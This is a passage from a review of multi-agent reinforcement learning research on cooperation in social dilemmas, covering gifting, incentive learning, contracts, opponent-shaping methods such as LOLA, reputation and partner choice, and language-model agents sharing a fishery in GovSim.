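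Each payer would still rather let the others pay, and three payments of 0.3 come to only 0.9, which is too little to stop a myopic finder. The payers also have to learn that paying is worthwhile. The recipient is rewarded without delay, but the payer loses reward immediately and benefits only after the recipient has changed its behaviour, which may take many rounds of training.

### What happened when agents could give gifts

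Lupu and Precup (2020), in *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether ordinary learners would find out that giving pays. They trained ten deep Q-networks in Harvest. Besides the usual beam for knocking out rivals, each agent had a second one that gave away 1 point, split equally among the agents within range. The researchers compared three rules for funding the gifts:

- The giver loses the point it gives.
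- Each agent starts the episode with 40 points that it can only give away.
- Each agent gets 1 point to give away for every two apples it eats.

Without gifts, the agents stripped the orchard between about episodes 1,500 and 3,500, then recovered by knocking one another out of the game, as in the 2017 study. The two rules that gave agents a separate budget did not change this collapse. When gifts came out of the giver's own reward, performance dipped only briefly and peaked nearly 2,000 episodes earlier.

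Generosity was probably not the main reason. Early in training, agents act at random, so they often give by accident and lose a point if anyone is in range. They can avoid this loss by knocking out their neighbours first, which Lupu and Precup think taught them to aim before the apples became scarce. While the other groups were collapsing, these agents fired about a quarter as often as agents without gifts, yet kept more rivals out of the game. By the end of training, agents had almost stopped giving under all three rules.

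### Working out what a payment will teach

Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, argue that adding a "give" action to an ordinary learner is bound to be difficult. Such a learner looks for the effects of its actions within one episode, but a gift affects the recipient's behaviour only after the recipient has learned from it. In their method, LIO, the giver therefore calculates how its payments will change the recipient's learning:

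1. The agents play an episode. Each has a separate neural network, the incentive function, that sets how much to pay the others for each action.
2. Each recipient updates its policy using its game rewards plus the payments.
3. The agents play another episode with the updated policies.
4. Each giver adjusts its incentive function to increase the game reward that it gets in the second episode, minus a cost for the payments it made in the first.

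The fourth step uses the chain rule from calculus. The giver multiplies the effect of a payment on the recipient's policy by the effect of that policy on the giver's own reward.

In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 1, 0 and 4, for example, cooperating costs the recipient of a payment 1 point and is worth 3 to the giver. If the giver pays c for cooperation, the recipient's gradient is c − 1, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the recipient's probability of cooperating changes by 0.1(c − 1). Each extra point of payment therefore raises the giver's next reward by 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. The giver can detect this benefit even while c is below 1 and the recipient is still learning to defect, because a larger payment slows the decline in cooperation.

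However, if the recipient currently cooperates half the time, that extra point costs the giver 0.5 on average. Because the method looks only one update ahead, a giver that counted the full cost would stop paying, even though the recipient's new habit might benefit it for many episodes. The weight on the cost therefore matters, and Yang and colleagues set it to 0 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 0.0001 in Cleanup. When the weight was too high, payments fell to zero before the agents had learned what payments could do.

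Two LIO agents provably learn to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but the proof also leaves out the cost of paying. It shows that agents can learn which payments change a partner's behaviour, not whether they would make those payments if every point paid were deducted from their own reward.

Payments carry more weight in the Escape Room, a game designed for the study. In one two-player version, an agent earns 10 by leaving through a door, but only if its partner pulls a lever at a cost of 1, so the best possible total is 9. Ordinary learners never cooperated, even when they had a "give" action for paying each other. LOLA, the earlier method that accounts for the partner's learning, succeeded in 2 of 20 runs with such an action. A LIO agent and an ordinary learner quickly reached a combined total close to 9. Payments counted in full in this game, though the giver's learning rate for the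 cost was only a tenth of its rate for the benefit.

In a small two-player version of Cleanup, one LIO agent cleaned the river while the other collected apples and paid it. Without payments, both agents went after the apples. Cleaning gave the cleaner no apples, but the payments gave it an immediate reason to stay at the river.

### Saying thanks with tokens

A LIO agent has to observe everyone's actions and model how the others learn. Phan, Sommer and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent cooperation from mutual acknowledgment exchange in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, propose a simpler exchange called MATE, in which agents need only their own experience and messages from their neighbours. After every step:

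1. Each agent checks whether its situation is at least as good as it expected. It adds its reward to the discounted value it now expects from the future, and subtracts the value it expected before.
2. If the result isn't negative, it sends each neighbour a token worth x.
3. A neighbour that receives the token makes the same calculation for itself, counting the token as extra reward. It replies with +x if the result isn't negative and −x if it is.
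4. Each agent adds the largest token it received and the lowest reply to its own reward.

An agent that takes its partner's coin will probably send a token, because the agent is doing well. The token is worth only 1 and the partner has just lost 2, so the partner replies with −1, which the agent receives immediately as a penalty.

The researchers tested MATE with tokens worth 1, running each method 20 times. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, MATE and LIO both reached high cooperation, while agents that could give gifts learned to defect. MATE did best in Coins with two and four agents, and LIO came second. With two agents, LIO's performance later declined, apparently because one agent collected most of the coins and paid the other to stay away. In Harvest, most methods performed about equally well with six agents. With twelve, MATE earned the most and its performance held steady, while the other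 groups gradually became more aggressive.

Another version of MATE replaced the long-term calculation in the first step with a comparison between the agent's present reward and its past average. These agents defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma and earned less than agents without tokens in Harvest with twelve agents. The tokens were the same size and arrived just as quickly, so an immediate incentive wasn't enough, and it also had to carry information about later results.

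An agent that sends a MATE token gives up none of its own reward, unlike one that makes a payment. When two agents cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, each receives a token and a positive reply, which raise the reward it trains on from the game's 3 to 5. The designer builds this exchange into the agents' training, so they don't choose whether to take part.

Phan and colleagues tested what happened when one agent ignored some or all of the protocol. In Coins with four agents, the group did worse than when every agent complied, but still better than ordinary learners. In Harvest with twelve agents, the group did no worse. The exchange can therefore work despite one defector, but we can't tell from these tests whether a whole group of self-interested owners would adopt it.

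### When the rewards change size

A token worth 1 may be too small if the game's rewards grow. A robot's reward might change, for example, because it depends on a market price or on a sensor that wears out. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* presents DRIVE, in which agents exchange the differences between their rewards. An agent that is doing at least as well as expected sends its latest reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with its own average reward minus the reward it was sent, and both agents adjust their rewards by this difference.

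Suppose one player in the Prisoner's Dilemma keeps defecting while the other cooperates. The defector reports a reward of 4, and the cooperator, which has been averaging 0, replies with −4. The defector ends up with 0 and the cooperator with 4. The table shows the rewards agents train on before and after the game's rewards increase tenfold.

| Training reward | Both cooperate | Defects against a cooperator | Cooperates with a defector | Both defect |
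|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original game | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| MATE, tokens worth 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| DRIVE | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| MATE after tenfold growth | 32 | 39 | 1 | 10 |
| DRIVE after tenfold growth | 30 | 0 | 40 | 10 |

Tokens worth 1 make cooperating at least as good as defecting in the original game. Once the rewards grow, defecting is better again unless the tokens are worth at least 10. DRIVE's incentives grow with the rewards, so cooperating stays the better choice.

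Training programs often rescale returns to a standard range, which makes ordinary learners insensitive to changes in the scale of rewards. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* explains that this doesn't help with tokens of fixed value, because rescaling leaves the ratio between the tokens and the game's rewards unchanged.

The experiments covered the Prisoner's Dilemma, Coins with two and four agents, and Harvest with twelve. With constant rewards, DRIVE and MATE performed about equally well in Coins and Harvest. The researchers then changed the rewards during training in four ways: steady growth to five times their original size, decay to about 2 percent of it, growth in steps, and irregular swings. DRIVE maintained its level of cooperation under the first three. Under irregular swings, its cooperation dipped whenever rewards came close to zero and then recovered. MATE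 withstood only steady growth, and only in Harvest. LIO was robust in Coins with four agents but did worse elsewhere.

DRIVE solves the problem of choosing the right size for the incentive, but it depends on agents reporting their rewards truthfully. With two agents, one that understates its reward takes that much more from its partner, so a selfish owner would have a reason to program its agent to lie.

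### Is the cooperation stable, or only bought?

An outside planner can also hand out rewards and punishments. In *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018), a planner watches two learners play and can raise or lower each player's reward by up to 3 points. It aims to increase the players' total reward from the game itself.

The planner's payments affect this total only by changing what the players learn, so the planner looks one update ahead, much as a LIO agent does.

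Each player had a single adjustable number that set its probability of cooperating, initially 25 percent. After 4,000 episodes, the researchers switched the planner off and let the players learn for another 4,000. The table gives the probability that both players cooperate, averaged over ten runs.

| Game | No planner | With planner | After switch-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.004% | 98.7% | 0.48% |
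| Chicken | 3.7% | 99.0% | 53.8% |
| Stag Hunt | 0.004% | 99.1% | 99.6% |

While the planner was active, the three games looked almost identical. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, its payments also fell towards zero, even though the players were still cooperating under the threat of punishment. Cooperation was rare at first, so rewarding it took few payments. Once cooperation was common, the planner spent less by punishing the occasional defection instead, which it rarely had to do.

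After the planner was switched off, cooperation lasted in the Stag Hunt, where mutual cooperation is an equilibrium and the players had no reason to leave it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player could again earn 4 instead of 3 by defecting, and cooperation collapsed. Mutual cooperation isn't an equilibrium of Chicken either, but the level of cooperation there varied widely between runs and might have fallen further with more training.

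Lupu and Precup ran a similar check on their Harvest agents by disabling both beams after training. Agents from late in training ate greedily and exhausted the orchard. The agents whose gifts came out of their own reward had been more restrained than the others, but only for a while in the middle of training.

A temporary planner is therefore most useful when cooperation is already an equilibrium and the agents only need help to reach it. Baumann's learners couldn't remember earlier rounds, so they couldn't punish defection themselves. Patient agents with memory might keep cooperating after a planner leaves if they had learned to respond to defection, but they have little opportunity to learn this while the planner does all the punishing.

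Baumann and colleagues also tested two restrictions, one of which let the planner only move rewards from one player to the other. Mutual cooperation stayed at 98.9 percent in Chicken but fell to 91.4 percent in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 69.2 percent in the Stag Hunt. The spread of the Stag Hunt results is consistent with about seven runs succeeding and three failing. If both hunters go after hares, moving points between them can't make that outcome worse for both.

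In the other test, the planner had to estimate the effects of its payments from play instead of calculating them exactly. Cooperation fell to 61.3 percent in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 52.2 percent in Chicken, even though the planner paid out several times as much. In the Stag Hunt, cooperation was still 96.0 percent. So the near-perfect results depended on good information about the learners. A planner with exact information also succeeded in a ten-player Prisoner's Dilemma.

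### Learning how to divide a shared pool

Some systems need a permanent planner because somebody has to divide what the group produces. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (Oin, Zou and Wang, 2026) studies networks of 50 individuals, each with a resource pool that it shares with its neighbours. Cooperators contribute to their own pool and their neighbours' pools, the contributions grow by up to 50 percent, and an allocation rule divides the result. An individual whose resources fall too low can't contribute.

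Two obvious rules for dividing each pool fail. If it is split equally, defectors get the same share as cooperators without contributing, and cooperation and resources fall almost to zero. If shares are proportional to contributions, defectors get nothing and become too poor to ever contribute again. About half the population keeps cooperating, and the Gini coefficient, where 0 means perfect equality, reaches about 0.65.

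The researchers then trained a neural network to divide the pools so as to increase average resources. In 200-step tests on networks with a few very well-connected members, nearly everyone cooperated and the Gini coefficient was about 0.3. They found that the learned rule protected poorly connected individuals from poverty, rewarded contributions by those with a middling number of connections, and stopped the best-connected individuals from accumulating too much.

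The planner needed guidance to find this rule. Seven of eight runs succeeded when it began by imitating hand-written rules, including one that mixed equal and proportional shares according to the state of the pool. All eight runs without guidance failed, with an average cooperation rate of 5 percent. Early mistakes by the planner can drive a population into defection, after which the planner sees few examples of cooperation to learn from. It had the same difficulty finding cooperation as the selfish learners described earlier, even though its reward was the group's average.

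The individuals in this model copy neighbours who are doing better rather than learning by reinforcement, so the result may not carry over to agents that estimate long-term returns. But Oin and colleagues show that a rule can be fair within each pool and still ruin the whole network.

### Contracts that agents sign before playing

Gifts and promises give a partner no reason to cooperate with a selfish agent in a one-off game. The partner can foresee that once it has cooperated, the agent will earn more by keeping its money. A binding contract removes the problem because the agent can't back out of paying.

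*Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) adds a negotiation before the game. One agent proposes a contract that sets how much reward agents will transfer to one another, depending on the state and their actions. If all the others accept, the transfers happen automatically during play. Otherwise, the agents play the original game.

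In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a contract might require anyone who defects to pay the other player 1.5. Defecting against a cooperator then yields 2.5, which is less than the 3 for mutual cooperation. Cooperating with a defector yields 1.5, which is more than the 1 for mutual defection. Each player should therefore cooperate whatever the other does, so no money changes hands. Unlike the envious agents' fines in Harvest, which destroyed reward, a contractual fine would go to the player harmed by the defection.

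Both players should accept this contract, because it raises their reward from 1 to 3. Neither player can leave all the payments to the other, since the contract takes effect only if both sign.

The main theorem applies to any Markov game in which the agents can observe everything and choose from a rich enough set of contracts. Every subgame-perfect equilibrium of such a game gives the group its highest possible total reward. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which every agent's policy is also a best response in situations that never arise, so no agent relies on a threat it wouldn't carry out. The result is much stronger than the folk theorem, which leaves mutual defection possible.

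The agents other than the proposer will accept any contract that leaves them at least as well off as they would be without one, so the proposer can keep the rest of the total reward. It therefore does best when that total is as large as possible, and it can set fines large enough to make every agent do its part.

The same reasoning shows why the result may be unfair. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the partner would get 1 without a contract, so the proposer could demand 2 points in addition to the rule against defecting. The proposer would then earn 5 and its partner 1. The total is still 6, the highest possible, but the theorem does not specify how the agents divide it.

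Contracts are also hard to learn to use because an agent can't judge a contract until it knows how everyone will behave under it, but agents don't learn how to behave under a contract until somebody proposes it. The researchers' training method, MOCA, first has agents practise under many different contracts, then trains them to choose which ones to propose and accept.

The researchers tested contracts in five games with two, four and eight agents, including simple dilemmas and simulations of traffic, pollution and a shared resource. A later journal version, *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues, 2024), reports on the same kinds of games. In Harvest, for instance, a contract can make an agent compensate the other agents when it eats an apple with few other apples nearby. The agent is then penalized for overharvesting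 as soon as it eats the apple, by an amount the agents themselves agreed on.

Contracts are the best fit so far for agents with different owners, since each owner can refuse and every owner who signs expects to gain. But the theorem and the experiments assume that nobody can break a contract. A simulation can enforce this by moving the points automatically, while outside a simulation somebody has to see who ate the apple and be able to collect the fine. If an agent can hide what it did or refuse to pay, the other agents have only its promise to rely on.

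## Can agents learn to cooperate when their rewards are left selfish?

Contracts and payments need somebody to enforce them. Some researchers therefore leave each agent's reward selfish and change how it learns, what it remembers or whom it trains with. Ordinary Q-learners sometimes collude under selfish rewards, but independent learners usually follow the gradient towards defection because each treats its partner's behaviour as fixed.

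### Anticipating the partner's next update

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, correct this omission with a method called LOLA. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the adjustable numbers that set the two agents' policies, and let V₁ and V₂ be their expected returns. An independent learner changes θ₁ to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent instead raises

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η ∂V₂/∂θ₂

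Here Δθ₂ is the next step the partner would take if it were an independent learner with step size η. The LOLA agent's own update, with step size δ, is approximately

Δθ₁ = δ [∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η (∂V₁/∂θ₂)(∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂)]

The first term is the ordinary gradient. The second multiplies how much the agent gains when its partner's policy changes by how much the agent's own policy alters the direction in which its partner learns.

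A simplified Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 1, 0 and 4 shows what the correction does. The agent cooperates with probability a if its partner has just defected and a + ρ if its partner has just cooperated, so a measures generosity and ρ measures reciprocity. The partner cooperates with probability q. Without discounting, the agent earns an average of 1 − (a + ρq) + 3q per round, and the partner earns 1 − q + 3(a + ρq). The partner's gradient with respect to q is therefore 3ρ − 1, which depends on the agent's reciprocity but not on its generosity.

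| What the agent can change | Ordinary gradient | LOLA's correction |
|---|---|---|
| Generosity (a) | −1 | 0 |
| Reciprocity (ρ) | −q | +3η(3 − ρ) |

An independent learner becomes less generous and less reciprocal. A LOLA agent also becomes less generous, but if η is large enough it becomes more reciprocal. Once its reciprocity ρ is above 1/3, its partner earns more by cooperating. The resulting strategy resembles tit-for-tat. A LOLA agent without memory has no ρ to change, so its correction is zero and it learns to defect.

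Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each agent −1 and mutual defection −2. The agents remembered one round and had a discount factor of 0.96. Over 50 training runs, pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 per round and played tit-for-tat 81 percent of the time. Independent learners averaged −1.98. In the game Coins, about 80 percent of the coins LOLA agents took were their own colour, while independent learners took coins regardless of colour.

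These LOLA agents could read their partner's policy directly. When they had to infer it from the partner's actions, the share of matching coins in Coins fell to about 60 percent.

Would a selfish owner choose LOLA? The table gives the average reward of the agent named in each row.

| | Against an independent learner | Against a LOLA agent |
|---|---|---|
| Independent learner | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| LOLA agent | −1.28 | −1.04 |

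The owner does better with LOLA in both columns, whereas a selfish partner is likely to exploit an agent given prosocial rewards. A more elaborate learner that models its partner as a LOLA agent earned −1.17 against one, so it had no advantage over LOLA. This comparison covers only three learning rules in one game, and other rules might exploit LOLA.

### When both agents use LOLA

A LOLA agent predicts that its partner will learn independently, so when both use LOLA, both predictions are wrong. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) describes how each agent then pushes ahead, expecting the other to comply. As a result, LOLA agents can move away from stable outcomes, even in very simple games.

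An agent could assume that its partner uses LOLA, but a partner that makes the same assumption is no longer using plain LOLA, and each further level of this reasoning has the same problem. In *COLA*, Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) measured how far the agents' assumptions were from what their partners actually did. In one simple game, with an assumed step size of 0.1, going from LOLA to the sixth level cut the error from 0.08 to 0.000002. With a step size of 1, the same change raised the error from 128 to 131,072.

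Willi and colleagues therefore trained neural networks to find a pair of updates in which each agent correctly predicts the other's update. These updates worked with a wider range of step sizes than LOLA's. But the researchers also prove that correct predictions don't stop agents from leaving stable outcomes, so the inconsistency can't fully explain that flaw. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the consistent learners earned close to the best total without finding tit-for-tat, which LOLA finds despite its mistaken assumption.

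LOLA's second derivatives are also expensive to estimate. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, derive a cheaper relative that needs only the agents' advantages. An advantage is how much better an action is than what the agent would get on average in the same situation. At step t, the agent replaces its own advantage A₁ with

A₁(t) + βγ × [discounted sum of its past advantages] × A₂(t)

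where A₂ is its partner's advantage and β sets the strength of the effect. If the agent has been doing better than expected, it favours actions that help its partner, and if it has been doing worse, it favours actions that hurt its partner. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, this again produced behaviour close to tit-for-tat. The agent's reward stays selfish, but its partner's results now enter its training, so it needs to know or estimate the partner's rewards. (*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) applies the method to language models.)

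### Looking across many updates

LOLA normally looks one update ahead. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) extends this to many updates. The agent plays a long series of games against a partner that updates its policy between games. The agent remembers the whole series and updates its own policy only at the end, so the rewards it learns from reflect how its play changed its partner's policy.

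Raising the discount factor γ wouldn't have the same effect, because a partner that learns only between games can't change its policy before the game ends.

The method, COALA-PG, also accounts for the partner learning from many games at once. If the partner learns from 100 games played in parallel, an action in one game contributes only about a hundredth of the partner's update, but that update affects how the partner plays in all 100 of the next games. COALA-PG therefore credits the action with later rewards from all the parallel games. It doesn't need access to the partner's policy or learning rule.

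What a learning-aware agent does with this depends on its partner. Against ordinary learners, it practised extortion, a kind of strategy that William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012. An extorter makes cooperation its partner's best choice but keeps most of the gain. With payoffs of 3, 1, 0 and 4, for example, an extorter could cooperate with these probabilities:

| Last round | Extorter cooperates |
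|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 80% |
| Only the extorter cooperated | 30% |
| Only the partner cooperated | 50% |
| Both defected | 0% |

Against an extorter, a partner that always defects soon earns 1 per round, while one that always cooperates earns about 2.14, so a selfish learner gradually learns to cooperate. The extorter then earns about 3.29, more than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation.

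When two of these extorters play each other, neither cooperates again once both defect, and each earns 1. But either could raise its reward to 2.14 by always cooperating, so both have a reason to become more cooperative. When Meulemans and colleagues trained two extorters against each other, both learned to cooperate.

The researchers found that far-sighted, learning-aware agents learned to cooperate only when they trained against both short-sighted ordinary learners and each other. Training against ordinary learners moved them from defection to extortion, and training against other learning-aware agents moved them from extortion to cooperation. A group of only learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection because none of them could observe another learning.

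This also helps explain a result from Meulemans and colleagues, who found that LOLA agents looking 20 updates ahead tried to extort each other and earned little. A LOLA agent simulates its partner's learning, starting from the partner's actual policy. After one update, the simulated partner is still much like the real one, which is itself trying to influence others, but after 20 updates the simulated partner has become easy to exploit.

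They then tested COALA-PG in a two-player version of Cleanup, in which agents can also freeze each other with a beam. COALA-PG agents got ordinary learners to do more of the cleaning and use the beam less, but those learners still earned more than they did with agents trained by the competing methods. When COALA-PG agents trained with a mixture of partners, they used the beam less against one another, divided the cleaning more fairly and earned more than agents trained by those methods.

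So learning-aware agents can cooperate in a game that requires many coordinated actions. But these tests covered only two players and five training runs, and the ordinary learners couldn't start from scratch because they would have learned too slowly.

### Learning to cooperate by meeting varied partners

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) removes the division between ordinary and learning-aware agents. Its agents are recurrent neural networks, which can use everything that has happened so far in a game to change their behaviour during that game without changing their weights. This ability is known as in-context learning. The weights change only between games, through ordinary reinforcement learning.

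Agents played a Prisoner's Dilemma of 100 rounds. In each round, both agents got 1 if they both cooperated and 0 if they both defected. If only one defected, it got 2 and the other lost 1. Each agent played half of its games against another learner and half against a fixed strategy defined by five random probabilities of cooperating: one for the first round and one for each of the four possible results of the previous round. The agents didn't know which kind of partner they had.

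The researchers tried two learning methods. Advantage actor-critic (A2C) is a standard policy-gradient method. Predictive policy improvement (PPI) trains a network to predict the actions, observations and rewards in a game. Before each move, the PPI agent uses these predictions to simulate 15 rounds and favours actions that lead to higher rewards.

With the mixed partners, agents using either method learned to cooperate with one another. Weis and colleagues then changed the training in two ways:

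| Training | What two learners did |
|---|---|
| Half the games against random fixed strategies, partners unidentified | Cooperated |
| Games against another learner only | Defected |
| Mixed partners, but agents know who they face | Defected |

In the last case, an agent received either the exact probabilities of a fixed partner or a signal that it faced another learner, so it no longer had to work out its partner's strategy from the partner's moves. It could respond appropriately to fixed strategies and defect whenever it saw the signal for another learner, which left both learners worse off than they were without the extra information.

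The researchers explain the cooperation in three steps and tested each separately.

1. **Adapting within a game.** They trained an agent only against random fixed strategies. It learned to identify its partner's strategy during the game and move towards the best response.
2. **Extortion.** They froze that agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. The frozen agent still adapted within each game, so the new agent could steer it into cooperating on unfair terms.
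3. **Mutual cooperation.** They trained two of these extorters against each other. Each pushed the other to cooperate more within a game, and training then reinforced the change across games.

In the mixed pool, all three happen together. An agent has to adapt because it keeps meeting unfamiliar strategies, and its adaptability gives other learners a reason to influence it. Each agent learns quickly within a game and slowly across games, so nobody has to assign the roles of fast and slow learner.

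The evidence for the third step is stronger for PPI agents than for A2C agents. PPI agents moved steadily towards cooperation, but A2C extorters cooperated at first and then, in some of the five runs, returned to defection. Weis and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. A2C agents did cooperate in the full mixed pool, where they kept meeting fixed strategies.

For PPI, the test without fixed strategies also changed the initial training. PPI's network normally starts by studying 200,000 games between random fixed strategies, but the researchers replaced these with games of random moves. This second change doesn't complicate the A2C result, which involved no such training.

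This approach needs much less than LOLA does. An owner could easily generate random opponents and would have selfish reasons to want an agent that adapts to strangers. But the evidence so far comes from small networks playing one two-player game, in which each agent sees every move its partner makes.

### Does gossip leave rewards selfish?

Reputations can still discourage defection in larger groups, where an agent may rarely meet the same partner twice. *Gossip Agents*, an October 2026 study, tests this in Harvest with ten deep Q-networks.

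Each agent forms opinions of the others it can see, following fixed rules:

- Eating one of the last two apples in the observer's view earns a bad mark, and standing next to one without eating it earns a good mark.
- If no apples are in view, every agent in sight gets a bad mark.
- Firing the beam at an agent in good standing earns a bad mark, but firing at one with a bad reputation doesn't.

Each agent then averages its opinions with those of agents within a certain distance. It sees other agents in different colours depending on its opinion of them, so it can learn to aim the beam at those with bad reputations.

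It sounds as if the threat of worse treatment replaces a cooperative reward. But the agents' rewards are not left alone. At every step, each agent trains on

apples eaten + its own reputation

where reputation runs from −1 to 1. An agent with a perfect reputation gets as much from it in one step as from eating an apple. The designers' rules therefore pay agents directly for sparing the last apples, whatever the other agents do.

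Agents with reputations ate more than 110 apples each per episode, compared with about 50 for selfish agents. But the bonus for a good reputation is large enough that a perfect one would bring in as much reward as those 110 apples in only 110 steps. The study doesn't include agents that can see reputations but get no reward for a good one, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the threat of being hit.

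The effect of gossip itself is easier to judge, because the researchers varied how far opinions spread while keeping the bonus. Even without gossip, agents ate more than 110 apples each. When opinions spread further, agents ate more apples and harvested later in the episode, and results were more consistent across runs. When opinions reached everyone, agents aimed the beam more accurately at those with bad reputations, but their earnings became less equal. Gossip therefore improved a result that agents had mostly reached without it. The study also assumes that agents report their opinions honestly, though an agent could gain by spreading lies about a rival.

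The same problem affects the study's Prisoner's Dilemma, in which 15 agents cooperated in about 95 percent of rounds. Defecting earns one point more than cooperating in each round, but the best reputation is worth two points more than the worst, so the reputation bonus alone can make cooperating more rewarding than defecting.

### Choosing a partner by its last move

Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019), in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, test the effect of information without such a bonus. Twenty Q-learners play a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 1, 0 and 4. Each round, every agent sees what the others did last and chooses one to play with, who can't refuse. Agents earn rewards only from the game, not from choosing a partner.

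When the researchers paired agents at random, the agents learned to defect. When agents could choose, their behaviour developed over thousands of episodes:

1. Agents couldn't yet choose partners well, so good behaviour brought no benefit and nearly all of them defected.
2. From about episode 2,500, they picked partners that had just cooperated, mostly to exploit them. But cooperators now played more often, and sometimes with each other.
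3. From about episode 5,000, more agents learned to defect against partners that had just defected, so exploitation paid less.
4. After about episode 15,000, most games ended in mutual cooperation, and tit-for-tat was the most common strategy.

A good record thus brought an agent more games, without any added reward for cooperating. More exploration through random actions sped up the early phases but lowered the final level of cooperation, while too little kept the group from becoming cooperative. Showing only the last move also puts agents that punish defectors at a disadvantage, because the punishment looks like defection to the next agent choosing a partner.

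This solution is hard to apply to Harvest. An agent can avoid choosing a known defector as its partner in a two-player game, but it can't choose who eats from a shared orchard unless it can keep others out.

### How well do these methods work with more players?

The methods replace a cooperative reward with different things, and researchers have tested them in groups of very different sizes.

| Method | What it provides instead | Largest group tested |
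|---|---|---|
| LOLA | A forecast of the partner's next update, used with memory | 5 |
| COALA-PG | A horizon across many updates, long memory and mixed partners | 2 |
| Training by Weis and colleagues | Memory of the whole game and varied partners | 2 |
| Advantage alignment | Information about how others are doing | 7 |
| Partner choice | Information about past moves | 20, playing in pairs |
| Gossip | Shared information, plus a reward for good reputation | 15 |

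The five-player tests of LOLA come from *Leading the Pack* (Souly, Willi and colleagues, 2023), which also tested Shaper, a method that, like COALA-PG, learns across many of its partners' updates. The researchers placed one learning-aware agent among ordinary learners in four repeated games with three to five players. Groups with a learning-aware agent generally earned more than groups of ordinary learners, but the advantage shrank as the number of players grew. In the three-player games, the Shaper agent exploited the others.

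Adding more Shaper agents helped in a game where only one player has to cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, groups did best when about a third of the players used Shaper, and beyond that the Shaper agents exploited the remaining learners too heavily. In two games that reward cooperation only if enough players take part, adding Shaper agents didn't raise the group's earnings. This suggests that Shaper may not help in large commons, where one agent's restraint achieves little unless many others join in.

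Advantage alignment has the most encouraging result in a shared-orchard game. Duque and colleagues trained agents in a seven-player version of Harvest, then tested five copies of the trained agent alongside two agents that exploit others. On a scale where a random agent scores 0 and a well-trained exploiter scores 1, their best agent scored 1.63. The best PPO agent with selfish rewards scored 0.94, and the best one trained on the sum of everyone's rewards scored 0.39. These scores come from the best of ten training runs, so they don't show how reliably the method works.

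The agents' behaviour also depended on β, the weight on other agents' advantages. At β = 0.5, most runs produced agents that ate as fast as they could. At β = 1, agents guarded a bush, ate from it with moderate restraint and fired at anyone who came near. The designers had to raise β further to get agents that shared the bushes. At β = 2, most runs produced agents that moved between bushes and left some apples on each. The agents that guarded a bush scored best against exploiters, so the headline result depends partly on keeping others out, as in the 2017 Harvest experiments.

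## Do language-model agents sharing a resource behave the same way?

Most of the agents described so far learned by playing a game and collecting its rewards. In most studies of language models, researchers instead describe the game in a written prompt, and the model replies with an action. The prompt may include how many fish the model has caught, but the rewards don't update its weights.

If agents like these exhaust a resource, training on short-horizon rewards in that game can't be the cause. They may have misunderstood the rules, made an arithmetic mistake, expected the others to be greedy, or carried over habits from earlier training.

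### Fishing from a shared lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation that several later studies build on. Five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose their catches, see what everyone took and then talk. The remaining fish double, up to the lake's limit. If fewer than 5 tons are left, the fishery collapses. Two other versions, about a pasture and a polluted river, use the same mathematics.

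Five agents can each take 10 tons a month indefinitely, which gives each of them 120 tons over a year. If they take everything at once, each gets 20 tons. Agents running on Llama-3, Mistral-7B or Claude 3 Haiku took everything in the first month of every run. As with the apples, this doesn't prove that the agents ignored the future, since they may have expected the others to leave nothing.

GPT-4o sustained the resource for all 12 months in 8 of 15 runs (53.3 percent), Claude 3 Opus in 7, GPT-4-turbo in 6, Qwen-110B in 3 and GPT-4 in 1. The other eight models in the main results did not do so in any run. Communication reduced overuse by 21 percent, and the agents used it mostly to negotiate.

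Piatti and colleagues attribute most of the failures to models not working out the long-term effects of their catches. Agents survived longer when the prompt had them consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did, which supports this explanation. However, the prompt also raises a moral question, so the improvement could have come from moral reasoning or from thinking about long-term effects.

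Models that reason well about a shared resource don't always manage it well. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) tested eleven models in a commons where some agents have more power than others. GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and o4-mini gave nearly perfect answers on several reasoning tasks about the resource, but their groups didn't sustain it as long as the best groups did.

Newer models do better in the fishery, but still not reliably. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. The fish still double each round, but every agent now needs 7 units per round to stay in the game. In some runs, agents could also write laws as short computer programs and vote on them. The table gives the share of 40 runs that lasted all 12 rounds without any agent starving.

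| Lake | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|
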